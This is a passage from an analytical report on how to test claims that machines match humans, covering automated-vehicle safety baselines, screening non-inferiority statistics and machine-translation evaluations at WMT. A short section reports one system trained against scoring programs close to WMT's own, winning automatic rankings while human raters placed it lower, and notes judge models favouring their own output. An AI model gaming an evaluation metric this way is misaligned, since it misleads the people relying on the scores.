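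Support for "careful and competent driving" as a benchmark rose when the facilitators explained that it meant better than average driving. They showed a graph running from dangerous driving, through average driving, up to careful and competent driving. Before the workshops, 37.9% of participants thought the benchmark was reasonable for automated vehicles and 44.8% were unsure. Afterwards, 72.6% thought it reasonable and 16.7% were unsure.

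The increase is large, but it doesn't show that the public supports the phrase as it stands. The participants were not a representative sample, and by the second survey they had heard the benchmark presented as a "golden standard". They endorsed the phrase together with this explanation, which appears in the government's consultation paper but not in the draft statement that the minister would apply. The researchers also went further than the government has, recommending criteria that equate careful and competent driving with "only the standard of the very best drivers". The government says only that it is better than average, a description that also fits many drivers who are not among the very best.

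When the facilitators described a road incident, participants rarely excused the driver and usually thought that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. Judging incidents this way, in hindsight, turns the careful driver into someone who never crashes, a standard no vehicle could meet. Asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of 84 participants chose independent certification or audit, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

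### Two ways to pick the drivers

According to the British consultation paper *Automated vehicles*, the Dutch vehicle authority (RDW) is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to be admitted to the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. The definition would apply to systems that keep a car in its lane, and it would let a tester find real people who meet it. Some of the British participants similarly suggested driving instructors or the advanced driving test.

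A definition like this picks out skilled drivers more reliably than careful ones. People drive at their best with an assessor beside them, and even a skilled driver may look at a phone on the way home. One Stirling driver made the same point about the ordinary driving test, saying it showed that a person was competent but not necessarily careful.

Under Principle 10 of the British draft, any human data used to judge a vehicle should come from comparable places and circumstances and be "sufficiently representative of GB drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". These criteria select for care but not skill, so a nervous beginner who is sober, attentive and law-abiding would qualify. The principle also makes Mobileye's American figure a poor baseline for Britain, which has considerably fewer road deaths than the United States.

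Excluding bad driving can change the baseline a lot. Suppose drivers in a region cover a billion miles a year and have 600 injury crashes, or 0.60 per million miles. If people who are drunk, distracted or breaking the rules drive 5% of those miles and have 240 of the crashes, the remaining, careful drivers have 360 crashes in 950 million miles, or 0.38 per million. A driverless fleet with a rate of 0.48 would crash 20% less often than the average driver but about a quarter more often than the careful ones. In this example, "equivalent to" careful drivers is therefore a stricter standard than "20% better than" average drivers, which was one of the proposals the Law Commissions received.

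The result depends on how reliably the police record bad driving. If they had identified only 150 of those 240 crashes as involving a bad driver, the rate for careful drivers would appear to be 450 ÷ 950, or 0.47, and the fleet would look almost equal to them. Distraction is easy to deny and often leaves no trace, so a baseline built from crash reports will tend to be too lenient.

### Equal to careful drivers, or better?

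The Act would allow the minister to ask for more than equivalence, and many people who responded to the government wanted that. In its submission, *Automated vehicles*, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) calls the careful and competent driver "a floor, not a ceiling". It argues that even careful people have momentary lapses, while automated vehicles have advanced sensors and don't get drunk, tired or distracted. It also believes that people are less willing to accept deaths caused by machines than by drivers.

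Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 DG Cities survey of 1,000 people. Only 36.8% were willing to use an automated vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver. The figure rose to 56.5% for a slightly safer vehicle and to about three in four for a much safer one. The workshops suggest that the wording partly explains the 36.8% figure, because people who take "competent and careful" to mean average will think they are being offered very little. Respondents also thought the roads were much safer than they are. On average, they guessed that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured in 2023, when the true figure was 29,711.

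Even if the survey is right, it doesn't settle what the legal minimum should be. A taxi company that needs passengers has a reason to exceed the minimum, and passengers who doubt the car is safe enough can decline to ride. Pedestrians and cyclists don't have that choice, so the case for a higher legal minimum is stronger for them.

The Law Commissions also raised the concern that, under a low bar, a fleet that only had to match the human average could occasionally crash the way a drunk driver does and still meet the standard. When a drunk driver kills somebody, the state prosecutes the driver rather than accepting the death as a normal result of motoring. Option A partly addresses this problem by leaving drunk drivers out of the baseline.

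Respondents also worried about who would be harmed. Transport for London wanted safety work to start with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 3,147 of whom were killed or seriously injured in London in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. Others feared that sensors would be worse at recognising children, wheelchair users or people with darker skin. In 2025, 59 people and organisations answered a question about a principle on equality and fairness, and 85% wanted one. Raising the overall safety standard would not guarantee fairness, because total injuries can fall while one group's injuries rise. A separate minimum standard for each group would address this more directly, though there would be little data on small groups.

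The government's main reply is that delay leads to more deaths. RoSPA accepts that a higher bar may delay the technology, but thinks that a bad early incident could halt deployment and cause a longer delay. As a rough illustration, suppose a fleet available now would prevent 20 serious injuries a year, and a better one, ready in five years, would prevent 50. Over ten years, starting now and upgrading later prevents 5 × 20 + 5 × 50 = 350 injuries, while waiting prevents 250. But if an early scandal halted the first fleet after one year and kept all driverless vehicles off the road until the end of year seven, starting now would prevent only 20 + 3 × 50 = 170. On these figures, starting now prevents more injuries on average unless the chance of such a scandal is above about 56%. That seems high to me for a fleet that is as safe as careful drivers, but public reaction to a single shocking death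 is hard to predict.

The government also objects that no higher standard has been defined. When it asked respondents what one would involve, many of the behaviours they listed were ones they had also listed for careful and competent driving. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a regulator that has a crash rate for careful drivers can define "20% lower" as precisely as "equal", and without that rate it can check neither. The government's better argument is that the UN rules use the same human standard, so a stricter British one would place extra requirements on developers and might lead some of them to launch elsewhere first.

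The Department for Transport has left room to raise the standard as the technology advances. The human baseline may rise too, because people are getting safer cars. In one assessment cited by the department, cars with low-speed automatic emergency braking had 38% fewer rear-end crashes than equivalent cars without it. A fleet that matched careful drivers when the minister authorised it could fall behind them a few years later, even if its own driving got no worse. Principle 10 requires human data from comparable places and circumstances, but it doesn't specify how recent the data must be.

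## How much evidence a parity claim needs

Once a regulator has chosen the people a machine must match, the number of cases needed to test whether it does depends mainly on how rare the measured event is and how small a shortfall the regulator wants to rule out. Cancers are rare among women who attend screening, and deaths per mile driven are much rarer, so parity tests in both screening and driving have to be very large.

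### Non-inferiority in cancer screening

Suppose a health service assigns women at random to have their breast images read either by doctors or by software. The doctors find 85% of cancers, and the service sets a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points. It wants at most a 5% chance of passing software that is really five points worse (a one-sided 5% test), and an 80% chance of passing software that is exactly as good as the doctors (80% power). The number of cancers needed in each group is then roughly:

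(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² = 6.185 × 0.255 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 631

The normal curve gives 1.645 for the 5% risk and 0.842 for the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much the two groups' results vary by luck, and the divisor is the margin squared. If six women in every 1,000 have cancer, finding 631 cancers takes 631 ÷ 0.006, or about 105,000 women in each group.

Small changes to the assumptions move this total a long way.

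| Assumption changed | Cancers per group | Women per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 631 | 105,000 |
| One-sided 2.5% test | 801 | 133,000 |
| Margin of 2.5 points | 2,523 | 421,000 |
| Software really finds 87% | 304 | 51,000 |
| Software really finds 83% | 1,846 | 308,000 |

The 2.5% test matches a 95% confidence interval, so a study that follows the drug-trial convention needs the larger number in that row. Halving the margin quadruples the required study size, so developers are tempted to argue for a wide margin.

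The total falls sharply if the doctors and the software read the same images. Only the cancers that one finds and the other misses then bear on which is better. Suppose that out of every 100 cancers both find 80, each finds five that the other misses, and both miss ten. Each still has a sensitivity of 85%, but they disagree on only 10% of cancers, and the calculation becomes:

6.185 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 247

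The study would need 247 cancers in all, from about 41,000 women, while two separate groups would need 1,262 cancers and 210,000 women. A reduction this large depends on doctors and software finding the same cancers difficult. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 25.5% of cancers, and the study would need 631 cancers.

### Rare events on the road

The best-known calculation for driving comes from Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They took the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was no higher. If a fleet's death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). At the human rate, that chance drops to 5% when:

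n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years.

One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, because the chance of at most one death, e^(−rn) × (1 + rn), falls to 5% when rn is 4.74. A second death raises it to about 578 million. If a fleet had one death in its first 275 million miles, its observed rate would be a third of the human rate, but the upper 95% limit on its true rate would be 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, so it would not have shown parity.

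A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would also probably fail the test, because it would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. To have an 80% chance, it would need a death rate about one-thirteenth of the human rate.

A fleet that is only modestly safer than people has to drive much further to show it, because it will have deaths of its own. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement, with 95% confidence and 80% power, would take about 11 billion miles, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. They noted that a non-inferiority test could need fewer miles. With the same formula and a margin of 20%, a fleet that was actually 20% safer would need about 2.8 billion. But that margin would allow up to 20% more deaths than human drivers cause over the same distance, which would be politically hard to defend.

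*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model for showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters little at 11 billion miles, because the safer fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance, and the 275-million-mile figure doesn't use the normal distribution.

Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are more common. If human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet needs 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that it is no worse, and 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement. A regulator can therefore learn about injuries years before it learns about deaths. But it can't simply infer the death rate from the injury rate, because a fleet might avoid most minor collisions and still make an occasional fatal mistake at high speed.

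#### Evidence from before the road test

Developers can have evidence besides mileage, such as simulation, design checks and verification of the car's backup safety systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reworks the RAND calculation to include the confidence an assessor already has from such evidence. The assessor states the probability that the car has met a demanding engineering goal, and the method then uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that probability.

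Suppose the goal is a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate. By their formula, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets this goal needs about 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as people. An assessor who is only 50% sure needs about 273 million, so the earlier evidence reduces the requirement by only about 2 million miles. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no driving. This is a sound way to combine evidence, but it shifts the dispute to how sure the assessor should be at the start, and a developer will usually be more confident in its own car than a regulator has reason to be.

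Both calculations treat every mile as an independent test with the same risk. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts this. The doubt is reasonable, because a million miles in one sunny suburb provide little evidence about a fault that appears only in snow.

### Errors in the reference standard

The calculations also assume that the right answers are known. Suppose 100,000 women include 600 with cancer, of whom doctors find 510 and software finds 474. The software is six percentage points worse and should fail a test that allows a gap of five. Now suppose the records wrongly list two in every 1,000 healthy women as having cancer, which raises the number of listed cases to about 799. If doctors and software flag the wrongly listed women equally often, the software still finds 36 fewer cases, but that is only 4.5% of the list,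 so it appears to be within the margin. Random errors in the reference standard make two readers look more alike, which helps the worse one. Collecting more cases makes the estimated difference more precise but doesn't correct this error.

Where no biopsy or other firm answer exists, researchers often treat the majority vote of experts as the correct answer. If three experts are each right about 90% of scans and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right 97.2% of the time, so a perfect program would score 97.2%. An expert on the panel would agree with the majority on 91.0% of scans, partly because the expert's own vote counts towards it. A program as accurate as that expert, but without a vote, would score 87.8% and appear about three points worse.

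Researchers can avoid this by scoring each expert against a panel of other people. Dropping the scans on which experts disagree is a poorer solution, because it removes the difficult cases and leaves a test that is easy for both the experts and the software. The bias can also favour the software, because a program trained on the panel's earlier labels may have learned the panel's mistakes, which the test would count as correct.

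In driving, the equivalent problem is unreported crashes. Kalra and Paddock give a human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated true rate of 382. If a fleet recorded every crash, however minor, and had 250 per 100 million miles, its rate would be 32% higher than the reported human rate but 35% lower than the estimated true rate.

### Testing many subgroups

Regulators reasonably want to know whether a machine works for everyone, but each subgroup needs its own evidence. If a health service divided women into ten groups by age and ethnicity and wanted the same assurance for each, the trial would need ten times as many cancers and over a million women in each arm. Even then, software that truly matched the doctors in every group would have an 80% chance of passing in any one group, but only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing in all ten.

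A developer can also exploit chance by testing many subgroups. If software and doctors are equally good and somebody compares them in 20 subgroups, testing each for superiority at the 5% level, the chance that the software appears superior in at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A claim that software outperforms doctors in women aged 50 to 54 is much more credible if the researchers named that group before they saw the results.

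### What an update does to old evidence

A fleet that takes years to collect its miles will not be running the same software at the end as at the start. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety design for self-driving cars, says that changing the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires testing on the same version, but says that a statistical model may allow some confidence to carry over to a new version.

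The strict view is right that miles driven on earlier software don't by themselves prove a new version safe. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and gets new software every two months, so each version covers 20 million miles. A version as deadly as human drivers would have an 80% chance of going those two months without a death. One five times as deadly would still have a 34% chance, so nobody could certify each version on deaths alone.

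Discarding all earlier driving experience after every small fix would be excessive. Zhao and colleagues distinguish minor changes from major ones, such as a new software architecture or a thoroughly retrained component. After a minor change, a developer might argue that the miles already driven still count as evidence because a simple backup system, which brings the car to a safe stop, still determines most of the risk. After a major change, or a move to another country, their method treats the old and new failure rates as different but related, and the assessor has to justify the assumed relationship.

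*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises later methods that count evidence from before an update towards the updated software, on the assumption that the update was an improvement. That assumption is often the point in dispute, since an update can fix nine situations and make a tenth worse. The same paper describes a more cautious approach by Bishop and colleagues, in which a company deploys in stages and expands only as it accumulates safe operation. A company could also release updates in stages, so that a bad one would reach only a few cars at first.

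Medical software is easier to retest because a hospital can run a new version on stored images overnight and compare the results with the doctors' existing readings. The main danger is that a developer who sees the results repeatedly will adjust the program to those images, so somebody else should hold the test set and replace it from time to time.

British respondents asked for vehicles to be re-authorised after major changes, according to the government's summary in *Automated vehicles*. The draft safety principles leave software updates to other parts of the scheme, such as the conditions attached to an authorisation. CIHT, the professional body for highways and transportation, asks how software whose behaviour may change will be certified and how much machine learning will be allowed under that certification.

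### Why Britain rejected a numerical target

These difficulties largely explain why the British draft principles contain no crash figure. The consultation paper, *Automated vehicles*, considered requiring automated vehicles to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to perform similarly to the safest share of those drivers, but rejected both options for now.

The department cited the small size of British trials, the late arrival of crash statistics and problems with the human baseline. Safety varies between types of road, official statistics may miss some collisions, and local data can be sparse. Some police forces have also had problems collecting data. The department doubts that these problems noticeably affect national trends, but they make local comparisons unreliable, including the one needed to assess a driverless taxi service in a single city.

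A trial as small as a million miles could meet or miss a numerical target by luck. At the American rate of reported injuries, human drivers would have a 46% chance of covering that distance without one.

Critics of the government's choice object that nobody can fail a standard without a number, and organisations with little else in common have asked for something measurable. In comments to the American regulator on the similar UN standard, the carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) complained that the standard "lacks objective measurement criteria" and that the rules never define when validation is sufficient. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group, thought that a hypothetical human driver was not enough of a standard without objective criteria. In Britain, ITS UK wants objective metrics to go with the draft. Cycling UK (2022) had warned that prosecutors and courts already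 misunderstand and misapply "competent and careful" in cases of dangerous and careless driving.

A car that runs a red light or fails to notice a cyclist can fail the draft's behavioural principles, so the objection is wrong if taken literally. But the claim that a whole fleet is as safe as careful drivers is about rates, and without a number nobody can say what result would disprove it. The government expects good behaviour to produce good outcomes, which is plausible, but only the outcomes can confirm it.

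The government's reasons also apply mostly to authorisation. A lagging measure is still usable in the minister's annual report on the fleet. It takes fewer miles to show that a fleet is dangerous than to show that it is safe. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of four or more deaths in the first 100 million is about 2.5%, so four deaths would be good evidence that a fleet was worse than that baseline. Showing that a fleet with one death was no worse would take many more miles. The minister could publish a threshold like this, based on British data and including injuries, before the first authorisation. That would partly answer CIHT's complaint that the draft does not explain how the minister will monitor safety.

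## Blind comparisons of machine and human translation

Most sentences have several good translations, and translators disagree about which is best, so researchers can't count mistranslations the way a regulator counts crashes. Instead, they show people translations without revealing which came from a machine, and ask for scores or preferences. The raters' judgement is the reference standard, so the result depends on who the raters are and how much of the text they see.

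### Microsoft's claim and two re-tests

Hassan and colleagues tested Microsoft's system this way in 2018, using material from 2,001 sentences of Chinese news prepared for the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly event where developers run their systems on the same new texts. According to *Attaining the Unattainable?*, by Antonio Toral and colleagues, bilingual crowd workers scored the translations from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time and in random order. Microsoft used quality controls but published little about the workers' language skills. It informally defined human parity as a bilingual person judging the machine's translation equal in quality to a human one. In the test, it treated the lack of a significant difference in scores as parity, although, as explained earlier, this does not show parity.

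Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's published scores and, like Graham and colleagues, found the human translations ahead only on sentences originally written in Chinese. The system scored more than six points higher on source text that had been translated from English, while the human translations scored barely higher. The likely reason is that translators simplify text. In samples of equal length, the original Chinese had a 13% more varied vocabulary than the translated Chinese.

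Toral's team also collected new judgements from two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology, who ranked translations of each sentence by a professional, Microsoft and Google Translate. The raters read the sentences in order and could see the source sentences before and after each one. Their rankings for the 49 articles gave 6,675 pairwise comparisons, which the researchers converted into scores (higher is better).

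| Texts and raters | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts, all raters | 1.587 | 1.231 | yes |
| First written in English, all raters | 0.772 | 1.059 | no |
| First written in Chinese, all raters | 1.939 | 1.199 | yes |
| First written in Chinese, professionals | 2.247 | 1.197 | yes |
| First written in Chinese, non-experts | 1.324 | 0.940 | no |

Two professionals are too few to represent a profession, and these two agreed only modestly (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Agreement among the non-experts was lower, at 0.13. Still, a study using only the non-experts could have reported parity on the same translations.

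Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the effect of context separately. They hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience and used only articles first written in Chinese. The translators chose between Microsoft's translation and the human one, either for a single sentence or for a whole article. One group saw the Chinese and judged which translation conveyed its meaning better, while the other saw only the English and judged which text was better English. To catch careless raters, the researchers included translations with the words scrambled and replaced one rater who did badly on these.

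| Question | Text shown | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Which conveys the meaning better? | whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Which is better English? | single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Which is better English? | whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Like Microsoft's crowd workers, the professionals had no significant preference on meaning when they saw single sentences. When they saw whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. Excluding ties, they chose the human translation 46% of the time for single sentences and 58% of the time for whole articles. If the ratings were independent, a change that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. On the quality of the English, which Microsoft's test had not asked about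 separately, they preferred the human translation even for single sentences.

A short invented example shows why context matters. The German word *Schloss* can mean either a castle or a lock. Suppose a program translates a German news item like this:

> The castle caught fire on Friday night. Firefighters saved the roof. The owner hopes to open the lock again in the spring.

A rater who sees only the third sentence, even with the German beside it, has no reason to object, but one who reads all three can see that the owner means the castle. Läubli and colleagues found a real case in a six-sentence article about an app. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while Microsoft's system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep the name consistent. Current language models can process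 a whole document at once, which removes this limitation.

### Five recommendations

The two teams later combined their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They also bought a second professional translation of the Chinese articles, from a company that had a native English speaker revise it. One of the researchers looked for errors in 150 sentences without knowing where each translation came from. The first human translation had errors in 81 sentences, the second in 103 and Microsoft's in 118. The second translation left out some of the meaning in 62 sentences, compared with 34 for Microsoft's and 22 for the first human translation. Professional raters who compared the second translation with Microsoft's for accuracy had no significant preference. Microsoft could therefore have "achieved parity"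 on accuracy by buying its human translations from a different company.

The paper makes five recommendations:

1. Use professional translators as raters.
2. Have them judge whole documents.
3. Ask about the quality of the language as well as the accuracy of the meaning.
4. Do not heavily edit the human translations for fluency.
5. Use texts first written in the source language.

Most of the five recommended changes make the test more like real work, since customers read whole documents and rarely order translations of translations. A sceptic could still object that all five favour the human translator, and that the researchers expected professionals to win. The fourth is harder to defend, because if a client normally buys heavily edited translations, the machine would replace those, even if they omit parts of the source. The list also lacks a non-inferiority margin, so researchers could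 follow all five recommendations and still claim parity when their sample was just too small to show a difference.

### Claims of "super-human" translation

At WMT in 2018, a system from Charles University in Prague scored significantly higher than the human translation from English into Czech. The organisers warned against treating this as evidence of parity. The following year they used only texts originally written in the source language and let raters see the surrounding document, and human translation significantly outscored the same system. The gap between their standardised scores was 11–22% when raters saw isolated sentences, 24% when they scored sentences in context and 39% when they scored whole documents.

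The 2019 round also produced new claims, including "super-human" translation from English into German. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), Toral re-examined claims for three translation directions, using more proficient raters and giving them more context. Only the claim for English into German held up, and only as parity, not superiority. That result shows that a stricter test doesn't automatically favour human translators.

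Researchers then moved from overall impressions to marking individual errors. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators marked the type and severity of each error in ten of the best entries from WMT 2020, including human translations, for English to German and Chinese to English. The usual scoring formula deducts five points for a major error, one for a minor error and a tenth for a punctuation error. The professionals ranked the entries quite differently from WMT's crowd workers and clearly preferred human translation. Marking errors also gives the developer specific judgments to dispute, which an overall score such as 74 out of 100 doesn't.

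### Where machines now match or beat professionals

By 2025 the results were very different. WMT had adopted much of the earlier advice, and its organisers chose especially difficult texts where they had enough material. For most languages, raters marked errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100, with the rest of the document in view. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives results for 15 language pairs with a human translation. The best machine translation scored higher than the human one in nine pairs, tied in one and scored lower in five. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system in 12 of the 15.

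| Translation | Human | Best machine | Better | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | human | professional |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | human | professional |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | human | professional |
| Japanese to Chinese | −3.5 | −4.4 | human | professional |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | human | paid crowd |
| English to Korean | −1.9 | −2.5 | tie | professional |
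| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | machine | professional |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | machine | paid crowd |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | machine | paid crowd |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | machine | paid crowd |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | machine | paid crowd |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | machine | paid crowd |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | machine | university |
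| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | machine | university |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | machine | university |

The negative scores are error penalties, so closer to zero is better. "Professional" includes some linguists as well as translators. The paid crowd consisted of bilingual native speakers with good records on a commercial platform, and the university raters included linguists, researchers and students.

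Human translation won or tied in five of the six language pairs that professionals judged, but in only one of the other nine. This fits the finding from 2018 that professionals see a wider gap between human and machine translation than other raters do. The languages themselves could also explain the difference, since developers have much less Icelandic or Estonian text to train on than Russian. To separate the two explanations, professionals and non-professionals would have to rate the same translations, as they did in the study by Toral and colleagues.

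Lenient raters do not explain all of the machines' wins. Professionals rated the English to Chinese translations, and they scored ten systems higher than the human translator. For Serbian, a researcher with experience of human translation re-annotated 40 documents after finding inconsistencies in the official ratings. Gemini again clearly beat the human translation, with a higher score and fewer errors. For the two pairs from Czech, the human translators had an advantage on speech because someone had already corrected the errors in their automatic transcripts, but they still lost overall.

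Professionals produced the human baseline under ordinary commercial conditions. Tom Kocmi, one of the organisers, and his colleagues note that these translations had not necessarily been checked as a sworn translation or a published book would be. Kocmi told the podcast of Slator, a language-industry news service, that the translators faced fatigue and time pressure and could not use machine output as a draft. He considers claims of human parity unreliable. These conditions matter less if the question is whether a machine could replace the translation a client would have bought, because much of that work is also done under fatigue and time pressure.

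Beating a human translator is also not enough if both translations are bad. The machine beat the human translator in Maasai, but at a level that the organisers call largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. Similarly, many systems asked for Egyptian Arabic produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Gemini scored only 60.6 in Egyptian Arabic, well behind the human translator and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

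Fiction received the highest scores and speech the lowest. From English into Russian, for example, the top score was 94.8 for fiction, 83.6 for news and 77.0 for speech. Errors in the automatic transcripts probably caused much of the trouble with speech. The fiction scores do not show that machines translate novels as well as literary translators do, because the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty, and raters who are looking for errors may give full marks to a translation that loses the author's voice.

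*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translation was in the top group in seven of 11 language pairs. In 2025 it was in the top group in six of 15. The languages and texts changed between the two rounds, so the drop is only a rough sign of progress in machine translation. Developers have also replaced the 2025 models with stronger ones, and some of the five human wins may no longer hold.

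The 2026 round is less useful for testing parity because much of the human baseline has disappeared, and a test without human translators can only show which machine is best. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten language pairs had no human translation of any kind. WMT (2026) told participants in its quality evaluation task that any reference translations would be machine output, either corrected by people or selected and reviewed by software. The quality of machine translation is part of the reason, since human references are expensive and no longer reliably better.

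Some of the 2026 language pairs included work by human translators, and *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports how a language model ranked it. Machine translations that people had corrected had an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. If human raters agreed, this would support the human review that the US health regulation requires. But the model may rank text higher when it keeps close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine output does. The paper leaves the question to the official human evaluation.

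### Examples chosen because machines fail them

High average scores can hide mistakes that a competent translator would rarely make. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected such cases in the Last Translation Benchmark. Its first version, which closed to contributions on 1 September 2026, has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Contributors wrote a difficult passage, a correct translation and one or more rules describing what a translation must get right. They could submit a passage only if at least eight of the platform's ten models each broke at least one rule. A second person fluent in both languages then checked that a human expert could reasonably satisfy all the rules.

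One example is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has different words for male and female nurses. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the word for women, although only men can hold that record.

The researchers compared the contributors' translations with those of 29 models on 911 text examples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. Twenty-two bilingual people also scored a smaller sample, first without the rules and then with them.

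| Measure | Human translation | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Examples passing every rule, according to six checking models | 90–99.9% | 37–44% |
| Average score from people who had not seen the rules | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| Average score from people who had seen the rules | 90.8 | 68.1 |
| General quality scores from six models acting as judges | 62–91 | 72–95 |

A passage entered the collection because machine translations of it failed, and its author's own translation had to pass. The pass rates therefore do not measure ordinary translation quality, and the researchers do not present them that way. The collection does show that leading models in 2026 still made errors that people could avoid, including in major languages and short sentences.

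It is less clear how serious these errors are. The independent raters saw a gap of only 4.4 points between the human translations and Gemini's without the rules, but 22.7 points with them. The raters may have missed real mistakes until they saw the rules. Or contributors who had spent time devising a trap may have thought it more important than an ordinary reader would. The nurse example suggests that both happen, since a Czech reader would notice the wrong word but probably still understand the sentence.

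The models could usually produce a good translation once they knew what to look for. When the researchers put the rules in the instructions, the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. When the models had to write their own rules first, it reached only 12.9%. Their main weakness on these examples was therefore noticing the difficulty. A hospital or court that hopes to fix machine translation with better instructions would need somebody to spot each difficulty in advance.

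### Software as the judge

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to judge translations. In the Last Translation Benchmark, all six judging models gave Gemini's translations a higher average score than the human ones, although Gemini's broke at least one rule in more than half the examples. Most judges also favoured their own translations. When software checked translations against specific rules, its rankings of the models agreed closely with people's rankings (0.91, where 1 is complete agreement), while rankings by general-purpose judges agreed only weakly (0.35).

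A model acting as judge may miss an error for the same reason that the translating model made it. If a model doesn't identify the nurses as men, it will not flag the same mistake in another model's translation.

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four models with human annotators. On some tasks the models agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another, but in most settings neither kind of agreement was high enough to be reliable. The models did worst on minor errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, two people's markings of minor errors overlapped by 0.33, while a model's overlapped with a person's by only 0.12 to 0.17. For major errors, the figures were 0.45 between two people and 0.31 to 0.43 between a model and a person. Parity tests most need accuracy on minor errors, because these increasingly decide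 which of two translations is better as machine translation improves. None of the four was among the strongest models of 2026, so stronger models may do better.

Smaller programs built specifically to score translations can miss that a translation is in the wrong language. Kanojia and colleagues used such programs to pick the best of up to 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. About 145 of the winners were in the wrong language. When the target was Belarusian, 63 of 198 winning translations were in Ukrainian or Russian, and when it was Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The text was mostly fluent and often received the top score. After discovering the problem, the researchers fixed it by adding a language check.

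Developers can also train a system to score well on automatic evaluations. At WMT25, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic scoring for nearly every language pair. Its developers had used scores from two automatic scoring programs as a training signal, one of which was closely related to programs that WMT used for the ranking. Human raters placed the system well below the leaders in several languages, including Japanese and Icelandic. A regulator that accepted automatic scores as evidence of human parity would give developers an incentive to train their systems the same way.

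### Patient instructions and other health texts

The US health department adopted its requirement for human review in 2024. When it proposed the rule, it said all the studies it had reviewed found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* describes some of the evidence. The oldest study the department cited was from 2013. A 2018 review covered 18 studies from 2006 to 2016 and compared systems whose methods have since been replaced by neural networks. The department also mentioned complaints about confusing translations on official websites during the Covid-19 pandemic.

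The error rates in those studies are a poor guide to how a language model performs in 2026. Even a 2021 study that the department cited, of Google Translate from English into Chinese, credited neural networks with large improvements. It suggested that medical jargon was no longer the main difficulty, and that a greater concern was common words with a special meaning in medicine, which can cause "subtle yet clinically significant errors". In English, for example, a "positive" test result is often bad news, and a patient told to take a drug "as directed" needs to know where the directions are.

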